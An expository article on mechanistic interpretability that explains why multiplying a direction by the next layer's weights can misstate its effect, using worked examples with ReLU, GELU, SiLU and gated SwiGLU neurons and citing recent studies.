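# Why next-layer weights can misstate what a direction does in a neural network

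## What a next-layer weight reading measures

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Much of the work concerns directions in the space of activations. For example, a language model might represent that a text is in French by shifting its activations along one direction. A researcher who finds such a direction will want to know what the rest of the network does with it.

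A next-layer weight reading is a quick estimate of what a direction does, made by multiplying the direction by the next weight matrix applied to it. A large product suggests that the next layer responds to the direction, and a product near zero suggests that it does not. But activation functions, normalization, attention and often dozens of further layers lie between that matrix and the network's output, and their behavior depends on the input. A direction with a large product may therefore have no effect on the output for a given text.

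### The parts of the network

Most of the relevant work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and updates it at every layer. This vector is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer "reads" from the stream by a linear projection and "writes" to it by addition.

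A standard transformer block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. In its simplest form the MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b) + c

where x is the residual vector, W_in has one row per neuron, b and c are constant vectors, σ is the activation function, and W_out maps the neurons' outputs back to the size of the residual stream. The number that neuron j computes before σ acts on it is its pre-activation, h_j = w_j · x + b_j, with w_j the j-th row of W_in. One common choice of σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Many current models use a gated MLP instead, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of x.

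A direction d is a unit vector in activation space. It may be a neuron's output vector, that is, a column of W_out scaled to length one. Many of the directions that researchers now study come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they train because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, approximate each activation vector as

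x ≈ b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d_i is a feature's direction, and f_i(x) is the feature's activation, which gives the size at which the feature occurs in x. A small ReLU encoder computes the activations from x, and a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero on any one input. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features and were trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a model with 512 MLP neurons.

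A transcoder resembles an SAE but replaces a computation instead of describing a state. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, again with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which the feature multiplies by its activation and adds to the output.

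Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, one can multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer and treat the product as a direct connection between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Between two transcoder features in different layers, the virtual weight is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. A next-layer weight reading, w_j · d, is the virtual weight from the direction d to neuron j in the next layer.

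### Why researchers read weights

Computing W_in d takes only one matrix-vector product and requires neither text nor running the model. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, contrasts this with activation-based methods, which need datasets on the scale of ImageNet to collect activations from every component.

Activations also show only what happened on the inputs that somebody tried. *Weight Oracles* (2026) points out that activation-based methods cannot reveal hidden behaviors unless the researcher already knows which inputs to probe. Dunefsky and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames switches on some later feature. That experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature stays off in some sentences where the Polish-surname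 feature is active. A weight, however, is the same in every sentence. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the larger goal as reading a network the way one reads a computer program.

Weight readings often make sense. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the embedding of every token in GPT2-small's vocabulary by the encoder vector of one transcoder feature in the first MLP. The top-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. They needed no example sentences to get this result, although training the transcoder had taken a lot of data.

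Two recent papers use this practice. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a paper on erasing knowledge from models, uses an MLP's input weights to identify what a group of neurons reads and its output weights to identify what the group writes. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) base a whole account of SAE features on such products. They multiply a feature's decoder vector by the matrices that form the next attention layer's queries and keys, and by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual vector into a logit, or score, for every possible next token.

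A weight reading can be partly right and partly wrong about the same feature. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that many of the strongest weight connections between features correspond to meaningful relationships. But for one feature in layer 20, the tokens with the strongest connections were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to the feature's behavior and don't activate it when the model processes them. A feature in an earlier layer does activate it, and the weights also showed an extremely strong connection between those two features.

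### Three quantities

Separating three meanings of "the effect of a direction" helps explain what went wrong in a case like that. Let x be the residual vector on some real input, d a direction, a the size of a step along d, and F some later quantity, such as a neuron's output, the output of the whole MLP, or the logit of a token.

- The weight reading is W_in d. One can look at its entries, w_j · d, or at its norm. Neither x nor a nor F appears in it.
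- The local effect is J(x) d, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the activation at x. It gives the rate at which F changes for a very small step.
- The finite effect is F(x + a d) − F(x), the change in F when one actually takes the step. To ablate an SAE feature with direction d_i is to set a = −f_i(x).

The weight reading is not an approximation to everything. If F is the vector of pre-activations, and one leaves normalization aside, then the finite effect is exactly a W_in d, for every input and every step size. So the weight reading correctly answers a narrow question, namely how far a step along d moves the inputs of the next layer's activation functions. It goes wrong when a researcher takes it as an answer about anything further on. Already for the output of the MLP above, the Jacobian is

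J(x) = W_out diag(σ′(h(x))) W_in

where the middle factor is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the activation function at each neuron's current pre-activation. The weight reading retains only the factor on the right.

The local and finite effects have an exact relation. Consider F along the line from x to x + a d, as a function g(t) = F(x + t d). By the chain rule its slope at t is J(x + t d) d, and the fundamental theorem of calculus then gives

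F(x + a d) − F(x) = ∫₀ᵃ [J(x + t d) d] dt

The finite effect is the sum of the local effects along the step. Multiplying the local effect at the starting point by a gives the exact finite effect if the slope is constant over the whole step. If the slope varies, the result is off by the accumulated difference from the starting slope, except where deviations in opposite directions cancel. For a smooth F whose slope along d changes at a rate of at most M, the error is at most M a²/2, so halving the step cuts this bound to a quarter. The finite effect is also the sum of the local effects in ReLU networks, since the slope is undefined only at isolated kinks along the line. For functions that jump, such as the JumpReLU in some transcoders, the sum must also include the height of each jump.

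The three quantities can differ even for a single ReLU neuron. Suppose that w · d = 2 and that F is the neuron's output. The table multiplies the weight reading and the local effect by the step size so that all three quantities have the same units.

| Pre-activation at the start | Step a | a × weight reading | a × local effect | Finite effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
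| −3 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the neuron is active throughout the step and all three values agree. In the second, it is inactive throughout, which the Jacobian reflects but the weight reading cannot. In the third, the neuron switches on halfway through the step, so the slope is 0 for the first half and 2 for the second, and the integral is 1. The last row is an ablation in which the neuron reaches zero after a quarter of the step and stays there.

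### What "first-order" means

Researchers sometimes describe weight-based scores as first-order approximations, and the word causes confusion. In calculus, the first-order approximation to a finite effect is the linear term of the Taylor expansion:

F(x + a d) ≈ F(x) + a J(x) d

The first-order term contains the Jacobian at x, which includes the slope of every activation function at that input. A next-layer weight reading is cruder because it drops W_out from the MLP's Jacobian and replaces every slope σ′(h_j) with 1, as though all neurons were active and linear on all inputs. In the second row of the table, the true first-order term is 0, but the weight reading is 2.

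The term "virtual weight" is also confusing because it covers both numbers that depend on the prompt and numbers that don't. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) compute the virtual weight between two transcoder features as the derivative of the later feature's pre-activation with respect to the earlier feature's activation. They hold attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs at their values on one prompt, so the result is specific to that prompt. They liken the resulting linear model to a Taylor approximation, which matches the real function at one point and diverges from it further away. They also study global weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt, and report that these were mostly rather difficult to understand. Part of the reason may be interference weights, which are connections that exist only because features have to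 share too few dimensions.

Transcoders make fixed weights more informative. In the formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its activation on the current input multiplied by a fixed dot product, so the input-dependent part is separate from the weight. SAE features on either side of an ordinary MLP don't allow this separation, because the derivative through the MLP changes with the input.

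Early work on SAEs had already found that the nonlinearity makes it hard to link features through the weights. In 2023 Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, extracted features from small language models and traced links between them by ablation. They took texts that activate a feature in layer 5, removed the layer-4 features one at a time, and kept the three whose removal made the biggest difference. Under the forum post that announced the work, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, a commenter asked for more research on how the weights compose such features. One of the researchers replied that the nonlinearity had made a weight-based approach hard to find. Given one dictionary of features for the residual stream and another for the inside of the MLP, one cannot expect to find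 the matching features in the second just by multiplying the first by W_in.

In the reply, the researcher still saw a smaller role for the weights. They might help find residual features that can activate an MLP feature on their own, provided one first scales each residual feature to the size it reaches on its most strongly activating examples. To find the features that cause the activation in practice, the researcher suggested methods that use a dataset, and products of activation and gradient. In the notation above, this means taking into account a realistic a, and then J(x).

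### When a score is faithful

We call a score faithful if it predicts the rank, sign and rough size of finite effects on real inputs. Rank is the order of directions by how much they matter, and it is usually compared using Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings are identical. Sign is whether the step raises or lowers F. A norm such as ‖W_in d‖ is never negative, so it cannot predict sign. Rough size means the right order of magnitude after applying one fixed conversion factor, which is needed because a weight reading is in units of pre-activation, while the effect of interest may be a change in a logit. Real inputs are texts like those the model processes in use, with steps no larger than the feature's own activations on them. A score that predicts rank but not size is good enough for choosing directions to examine, but not for concluding that a direction is harmless.

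Published checks tend to cover part of this. Ameisen and colleagues used prompt-specific graphs to compute the influence of one feature on another, compared it with the effect of ablating the earlier feature, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This correlation measures agreement in rank, and the influence scores already contain a good deal of information about the input.

Liu and Deng tested a score that uses only weights. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they picked 100 features per layer whose products with the model's token matrices pointed to a coherent group of tokens. They removed each feature on the prompt that activates it most and measured how much the logit of its top token changed. For comparison, they removed a feature that had a matched norm and was active at the same position, but whose products showed no coherent group. The selected feature had the larger effect in 88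 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median logit change was 0.8 to 7.1 for selected features and 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features.

This is strong evidence that weights can separate features with a sizable effect on a given token from features with almost none. It is weaker evidence on the other points, because Liu and Deng compared absolute changes, which doesn't test the sign, and used each feature's most activating prompt, where the step is largest. They also tested a favorable path. A feature's direct route to the unembedding passes through a final normalization but no activation function, whereas a direction that acts through the next MLP has to pass through σ.

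## How an activation function changes the effect of a direction

Let u_j be the j-th column of W_out, the vector that neuron j multiplies by its output and adds to the residual stream. Applying the Jacobian of an ungated MLP to d then gives a sum with one term for each neuron:

J(x) d = W_out diag(σ′(h)) W_in d = Σ_j σ′(h_j) (w_j · d) u_j

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) derive the same product for SAE features in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They replace d with a feature's decoder vector and apply the encoder of a second SAE to the result. Their version needs only three matrix multiplications and a few elementwise operations, so including the slopes takes little extra compute once the model has run on an input.

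A next-layer weight reading keeps only w_j · d from each neuron's term. It omits the output vectors, so it can't show when two neurons' contributions cancel because they point in opposite directions. For example, the norm ‖W_in d‖ sums squares, which cannot cancel. The product W_out W_in d restores the output weights without requiring data, but it sets every activation slope to 1, so it may subtract contributions that never occur.

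### An example with two neurons

In an example MLP, two ReLU neurons feed a single output number, each with an output weight of 1. The dot product of d with the input weights is 2 for neuron 1 and 0.5 for neuron 2. On the current input, neuron 1 has a pre-activation of −5 and neuron 2 has a pre-activation of 1. Going by the weights, neuron 1 responds to d four times as strongly as neuron 2, and the composed product is 2.5.

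A step of size 1 along d raises the pre-activations to −3 and 1.5. Neuron 1's pre-activation is still negative, so its output stays at 0, while neuron 2's output rises from 1 to 1.5. The MLP's output therefore rises by 0.5. Neuron 1 would contribute only at steps larger than 2.5.

If the output weights are instead 1 and −4, the same step changes the output by −4 × 0.5 = −2, because neuron 1 stays inactive. The composed product is 1 × 2 + (−4) × 0.5 = 0, which wrongly suggests that the MLP ignores d. The two contributions cancel only on inputs where both neurons are active. If neuron 1 had a pre-activation of 5 instead of −5, the step would raise its output by 2 and the total change would be zero. The composed product is correct for such an input, but the norm ‖W_in d‖, which is about 2.1 in all of these cases, wrongly suggests that the step affects the output.

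### The slopes of ReLU, GELU and SiLU

The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, so for a single ReLU neuron and a small step, the weight reading is either correct or too large, and never has the wrong sign. This isn't true for the smoother functions that most current language models use, usually GELU or SiLU.

Huang (2024), in *Expanded Gating Ranges Improve Activation Functions*, writes all three functions in the form σ(h) = h g(h), where g is a gate with values between 0 and 1. The ReLU's gate jumps from 0 to 1 at h = 0. The GELU's gate is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and the SiLU's is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−h)). By the product rule,

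σ′(h) = g(h) + h g′(h)

The smooth gates increase everywhere, so g′ is positive and the second term has the sign of h. When h is sufficiently negative, this term outweighs the first and makes the slope negative. When h is positive, it can raise the slope above 1. The GELU, as defined in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), has a slope that ranges from about −0.13 at h = −√2 to about 1.13 at h = √2. The SiLU's slope ranges from about −0.10 at h ≈ −2.4 to about 1.10 at h ≈ 2.4, according to *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

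*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) points out that the SiLU is negative for every negative input but approaches zero far to the left, so it must have a minimum in between. This minimum is about −0.28, at h ≈ −1.28. The GELU has a minimum of about −0.17, at h ≈ −0.75. To the left of the minimum, the slope is negative, so raising a neuron's pre-activation lowers its output, and a direction with a positive product has a negative effect.

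| Pre-activation | ReLU slope | GELU slope | SiLU slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.09 |

With SiLU neurons in the two-neuron example, the step from −5 to −3 lowers neuron 1's output by 0.11, even though neuron 1 has the largest positive product. With both output weights at 1, the total change is 0.39 instead of 0.5.

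These negative values are small, but two sets of experiments suggest that models rely on them. Huang trained 12-layer language models with an activation function whose slopes stay between 0 and 1. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.13, compared with 17.58 for the GELU. When Huang let the gate take values both below 0 and above 1, perplexity fell to 17.36. Allowing only the values below 0 lowered it to 17.53, while allowing only those above 1 lowered it to just 18.08, so most of the gain came from the negative values.

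In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected the neurons in trained models whose pre-activations deviate most from a bell curve. They set only the negative pre-activations of these neurons to zero, just before the activation function. Doing this to 2 percent of the neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while doing it to randomly chosen neurons did far less damage. Doing it to 1 percent also made the models much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. These models are gated, and the experiment tests the neurons' negative outputs rather than their slopes, but it does show that not every neuron with a negative pre-activation can be treated as switched off.

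### What sets the pre-activations

Since the slope depends on h_j, everything that contributes to h_j helps decide whether the weight w_j · d matters. If one writes the residual vector as a sum of SAE features and leaves out normalization and the SAE's reconstruction error, the pre-activation is

h_j = B_j + f_1(x) (w_j · d_1) + f_2(x) (w_j · d_2) + …

where B_j combines the neuron's own bias with the contribution of the SAE's constant vector. Each feature's product with w_j appears here twice over, in a sense: it determines how far that feature moves the neuron, and it also helps set the slope that applies to all the other features.

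Two features can therefore have an effect together that neither has alone. Suppose that B_j = −3 and that each of two features adds 2 when active. With one active, the pre-activation is −1 and a ReLU neuron outputs 0. With both active, the pre-activation and output are both 1, so the neuron computes a logical AND. If the features usually occurred at twice that size, each would add 4 and could activate the neuron alone, so the same weights would compute something closer to an OR.

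When both features are active at their original size, removing either one alone takes the neuron's output from 1 to 0. The two separate effects add up to −2, although the original output was only 1. A third feature that subtracts 2 would keep the neuron off even with the first two present. Small changes to those two features would then have no effect on the output, whatever their products with the neuron's weights.

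Biases shift a neuron's threshold, but in many models they contribute little to its starting point. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and ungated GELU neurons. A neuron's average pre-activation is the sum of its bias and the product of its input weights with the average input vector. In Phi-2's middle layers, this product was typically 48 to 56 times as large as the bias. It kept the median neuron's average pre-activation between about −1.1 and −1.6. The median neuron's pre-activation was above zero at only 7.6 percent of token positions, compared with 48 percent in an untrained copy of the model.

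To check that the average direction has this role, Tuomi removed the residual stream's component along it at layer 10. The share of neuron outputs above 0.5 rose from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. Removing the same amount along a random direction raised the share by only 0.15 percentage points. Removal also changes the normalization that follows, so Tuomi then replaced the component with an equally large one along a random direction. Most of the increase remained.

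An unusual input can do the same without any editing. When the text was a single repeated token, normalization shrank the average component, and neurons in layer 24 were active 79 percent of the time instead of 9 percent. A different and much larger set of weights therefore affected the layer's output, although the weights themselves hadn't changed.

At the pre-activations Tuomi measured in Phi-2, the GELU's slope is between −0.10 and −0.13, close to its lowest possible value. For a median neuron at its average pre-activation, reading the effect of a small step from the weights alone therefore gives the wrong sign and a size about eight to ten times too large. A researcher who looked only at W_in and the biases would expect pre-activations near zero, where the slope is about 0.5. Pre-activations on individual tokens vary around a neuron's average, so the slope on any one token may be quite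 different. Tuomi found negative average pre-activations with the same origin in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, TinyLlama and SmolLM2 families. They were absent from two OPT models, the only ReLU models in the comparison, where another bias cancels the average direction.

### How close neurons are to their thresholds

A ReLU-type neuron has a slope of zero when its input is below zero, so counting zero activations shows how many weights matter on a typical token. *BitSparse* (2026) reports these counts for two language models that use a squared ReLU, which outputs h² when the input h is positive and 0 otherwise. In Nemotron-H-8B, 92.7 percent of the MLP activations were zero, with little variation between batches of text. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share started at around half and rose quickly during training to 82 percent. So on a typical token in Nemotron-H-8B, more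 than 90 percent of the entries of W_in d do not influence the effect of a small step along d. The remaining neurons have a slope of 2h, so the effect of their entries varies with h.

Smooth activation functions make the question harder to answer. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, note that current models have many activations near zero but essentially none exactly zero. They set the smallest activations to zero and found that they could generally remove a larger share in larger models before accuracy fell by 1 percent. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a gated model, where the distribution of neuron outputs has a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides.

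A neuron's output can be near zero even when its slope is not. A GELU neuron outputs almost nothing at a pre-activation of either −5 or 0, but its slope is about 0 at −5 and 0.5 at 0. Counting small outputs therefore doesn't distinguish neurons far below their thresholds from neurons right at them.

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) recorded neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small on 500,000 tokens and describes them as near-binary switches. Seven of them are active by default, with outputs above 0.1 on an average of 74.5 percent of tokens. But their outputs exceed 0.5 on only 50.9 percent of tokens, and 1.0 on only 23.4 percent. These neurons therefore have outputs between 0.1 and 1 on about half of all tokens, which corresponds to GELU pre-activations between roughly 0.2 and 1.1. A step that lowers a pre-activation in this range by about 1 would bring it close to zero or below.

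Whether such a neuron counts as "always on" also depends on the text. Balogh fitted a linear function to the layer and sorted tokens by how far the real MLP departed from it. The seven neurons were active 75 to 99 percent of the time among the quarter of tokens with the smallest departures, but only 16 to 26 percent of the time among the 5 percent with the largest. Another neuron, almost never active in the first group, was active on 81 percent of the second. Someone who checked the neurons on mostly ordinary tokens would get the wrong slopes for the tokens on which the MLP is least linear.

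The composed product assumes that every neuron has a slope of 1, and these measurements show that this is far from typical. None of them gives the share of neurons in a current large model that a step of realistic size would push across their thresholds.

### Rescaling a neuron

The norm ‖W_in d‖ has another problem, which would remain even if every neuron were active. For any positive number c, ReLU(c h) = c ReLU(h), so multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by c and dividing its output weights by c can change the norm without changing the network's output on any input. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) treats all networks related by such rescalings, with a separate c for each neuron, as versions of a single function. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that the rescaling changes only the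 lengths of a neuron's input and output weight vectors, not their directions.

In the two-neuron example, suppose we multiply neuron 2's input weights and bias by 100 and divide its output weight by 100. A step of size 1 along d still changes the output by 0.5, but the product of neuron 2's input weights with d goes from 0.5 to 50, and the norm ‖W_in d‖ goes from about 2 to about 50. Judged by these products, neuron 2 now looks 25 times as important as neuron 1, instead of a quarter as important.

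Rescaling can also reverse the order of two directions. If even one neuron has a larger product with d than with another direction e, a large enough c for that neuron gives d the larger norm. A ranking of directions by ‖W_in d‖ therefore depends on the particular weights, and another set that computes the same function may reverse it. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) mentions that the symmetry also undermined attempts to measure how broad a minimum of the training loss is from the curvature around it.

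In practice the lengths are less arbitrary than this symmetry implies. Many training procedures penalize the sum of squared weights. Rescaling a neuron changes its share of the penalty, ignoring the bias, to c²‖w_j‖² + ‖u_j‖²/c², which is smallest when the rescaled input and output weights have equal length. This penalty pulls each neuron toward that balance, though the network can also adjust scale through the learned scale factors in normalization layers. The symmetry is also exact only for the ReLU. The GELU and the SiLU curve around zero, so rescaling a neuron changes its behavior there, although far from zero they behave much like a ReLU.

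A simple fix is to multiply the size of each product by the length of the neuron's output vector, giving ‖u_j‖ |w_j · d|, which doesn't change under rescaling. The composed product W_out W_in d doesn't change either, but neither quantity includes the activation function's slopes.

### Where the weight reading holds up

In the simplest case, the neurons that respond to d stay well above zero throughout the step on nearly all the inputs of interest. Their slopes are then close to 1, and if the other neurons contribute little, the composed product gives both the sign and the size of the effect. The norm ‖W_in d‖ matches the size of the effect only if the neurons' output vectors also have equal length and are perpendicular to each other. They cannot all be perpendicular in an MLP with more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, and transformer MLPs commonly have about four times as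 many neurons as dimensions.

Weights are also reliable for comparing many directions at a single ReLU neuron, because a ReLU's output never falls when its pre-activation rises. For any one input and step size, and leaving normalization aside, a direction with a larger w_j · d produces an output at least as high as a direction with a smaller one, though many directions may tie at zero. This helps explain why the Polish surname endings came out so clearly when Dunefsky and colleagues ranked tokens by their products with one transcoder feature. The guarantee fails for a GELU or SiLU to the left of the function's minimum, where the output falls as the pre-activation rises.

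A whole MLP can also be close to linear on average. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) replaced MLPs one at a time with linear functions fitted to 10,000 tokens. This raised perplexity by only 1.6 to 2.5 percent in layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium, but by 12.3 percent in that model's last layer and 513 percent in the first layer of Pythia-2.8B.

This supports weight readings less than it may seem to, because the fitted matrix is not W_out W_in. If the inputs followed a Gaussian distribution, the best linear fit would be the average Jacobian, W_out diag(s) W_in, where s_j is the average slope of neuron j. Real activations aren't Gaussian, but the formula shows that the fit depends on average slopes, which come from the data and can't be read from the weights alone. The fit can also be good on average and still make large errors on rare directions.

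The tokens that require the nonlinearity are also hard to set aside. Balogh used a set of Wikipedia articles to list 221 such tokens for one layer. Of the 149 that could be checked in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still qualified. How strongly a token required the nonlinearity in one set of articles had almost no correlation (0.04) with how strongly it did in the other.

Finally, a small weight reading tells one more than a large one. No slope of the ReLU exceeds 1, and none exceeds about 1.13 for the GELU or 1.10 for the SiLU. If m is this maximum and ‖W_out‖ is the largest factor by which W_out can stretch a vector, then for every input and every positive step size a,

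‖MLP(x + a d) − MLP(x)‖ ≤ m a ‖W_out‖ ‖W_in d‖

When the right-hand side is small for the largest step that occurs in practice, the MLP cannot respond strongly to d on any input. There is no matching lower bound, because the neurons with large products may all be switched off. The squared ReLU has no such upper bound, because its slope keeps growing with h. The upper bound covers only this MLP, and later layers can still read d from the residual stream.

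## How gated MLPs make the effect depend on a second direction

In an ungated MLP, a direction d has one dot product with each neuron's input weights, w_j · d, and the neuron's pre-activation determines how much that product matters. Most recent open models, including the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. A direction therefore has two dot products with each neuron, one for each reading, and the effect of each product depends on the other reading.

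### A step along d in one gated neuron

The most common gated MLP is SwiGLU. Leaving out biases and normalization, a SwiGLU neuron computes a gate reading g = w_gate · x and an up reading u = w_up · x, which are both single numbers. Its output is

y = SiLU(g) u

and the MLP adds y w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is the neuron's output vector. Gemma models use GeGLU, which has a GELU in place of the SiLU.

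Let p = w_gate · d and q = w_up · d. A step of size a along d changes the output to SiLU(g + a p)(u + a q). By the product rule, the rate of change at a = 0 is

SiLU′(g) u p + SiLU(g) q

The first term is the effect through the gate, which is proportional to the up reading. The second is the effect through the up weights, which is proportional to the gate's output. The second-order terms are

a² [SiLU′(g) p q + ½ SiLU″(g) u p²]

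The SiLU″ term comes from the curvature of the activation function. The p q term arises because the step changes both factors at once, so it remains even where SiLU is nearly linear.

If d affects only the up reading (p = 0), a step of size a along d changes the output by exactly a · SiLU(g) · q, for any a. With q = 1, the effect per unit is 3.93 at g = 4 and −0.07 at g = −4. These effects have opposite signs and differ in size by a factor of about 55, even though the weights are the same.

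If d affects only the gate (q = 0), the output changes by u [SiLU(g + a p) − SiLU(g)]. This is the effect on an ungated SiLU neuron, multiplied by u. With p = 1 and g = 4, the local effect is 2.11 when u = 2 and −2.11 when u = −2. When u = 0, the output does not change.

| g | u | p | q | Step a | a × local effect | Finite effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
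| −4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 2.11 | 2.08 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −2.11 | −2.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +2 | 0 | 3.52 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −7.89 | −3.52 |

The last two rows show how much the p q term can matter. In the fifth row, both readings start at zero, so a tiny change in either one is multiplied by almost nothing. A step of 2 raises both, and their product is large. The sixth row shows the ablation of a feature that supplies all of both readings. Here the local effect overstates the change by a factor of more than two, because each of its terms holds the other factor at its starting value. For a plain product g u, the factor would be exactly two, since the output falls by g u and the local estimate of the fall is 2 g u.

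In a gated MLP, a next-layer weight reading of d gives two products per neuron, one with the gate weights and one with the up weights. A researcher could ignore the gate and compute W_out W_up d, but this assumes that d doesn't affect any gate and that SiLU(g) = 1 for every neuron, which is true only at g ≈ 1.28. The entries of W_up d are also partly arbitrary, as in ReLU networks, because a neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing the MLP's output. Here the scale factor can even be negative, so each entry's sign is arbitrary too.

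Small products are also weaker evidence of a small effect than in an ungated MLP. There, the product is multiplied only by the activation's slope, which for a SiLU never exceeds about 1.10. In a gated MLP, p is also multiplied by u, and q is multiplied by SiLU(g), and neither factor has a fixed limit. For example, q = 0.1 contributes an effect of about 1 per unit when g = 10. Normalization limits the length of x, so a bound still exists, but it is much looser. The weights guarantee that d has no effect on the neuron only when both products are zero.

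### Large effects that average to zero

A common way to reduce dependence on the input is to average the local effect over many tokens. For one neuron, this gives

p · mean[SiLU′(g) u] + q · mean[SiLU(g)]

Suppose that d affects only the gate, with p = 1, and that g is always 4 while u is 2 on half of the tokens and −2 on the other half. The effect then has magnitude 2.11 on every token but averages to zero. In general, the first mean is zero when u averages zero and is uncorrelated with the gate's slope. An average Jacobian would then give zero for d, even though ‖W_gate d‖ correctly shows that the gate responds to it.

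Averaging the size or the square of the effect across tokens avoids this problem. The neurons' contributions should be added up within each token first, so that neurons that really cancel each other still do.

Up readings seem to take both signs about equally often when a neuron's output is large. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* plots the joint distribution of g and u for a neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Most of its activations had a positive gate, and among these, positive and negative up readings were equally common. The paper describes these two groups, positive gates with either positive or negative up readings, as the general pattern for large activations. It doesn't average the effect of particular directions, but balanced signs would make such an average misleading.

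The second mean can also mislead because a few tokens may dominate it. Ge, Yang and Nie trained small SwiGLU language models for *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). In a model with 30 million parameters, only 5.0 percent of gate readings exceeded about 0.88, but they accounted for 51 percent of the sum of squared gate outputs. If a direction has the same q with every neuron and no effect on the gates, about half of its squared effect on neuron outputs would therefore come from those 5 percent of readings. Removing the gate's positive tail from the trained model raised its loss from 3.55 to 4.51.

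The size of these multipliers depends on both the gate function and the task. Ge and colleagues also trained models with a gate that peaks at 0.88 and falls back toward zero. The 30-million-parameter version had only 0.12 percent higher loss, but readings beyond the peak accounted for just 8 percent of the squared gate outputs.

### How the preferred input direction changes

The direction that most increases a neuron's output also depends on the two readings. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) ≈ g and SiLU′(g) ≈ 1, so the gradient of the output with respect to x is approximately

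u w_gate + g w_up

If g and u are similar in size, the neuron's preferred direction is along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative. A neuron's gate and up weights are usually close to perpendicular, so if they are also similar in length, the two preferred directions are close to perpendicular too.

For example, let w_gate and w_up be perpendicular with length 1, and let d point along their sum, so that p = q = 0.71. At g = u = 4, the local effect of d is 5.75. At g = 4 and u = −4, it is −0.20, because the effects through the gate and up weights almost cancel. In the second case, the local effect predicts a change of −0.80 for a large step of a = 4, but the output rises by 7.72, mostly because of the p q term.

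*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested the prediction on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B. On strong activations, the average gradient directions roughly matched w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate. The paper therefore treats each neuron as two features, one for each sign of its output.

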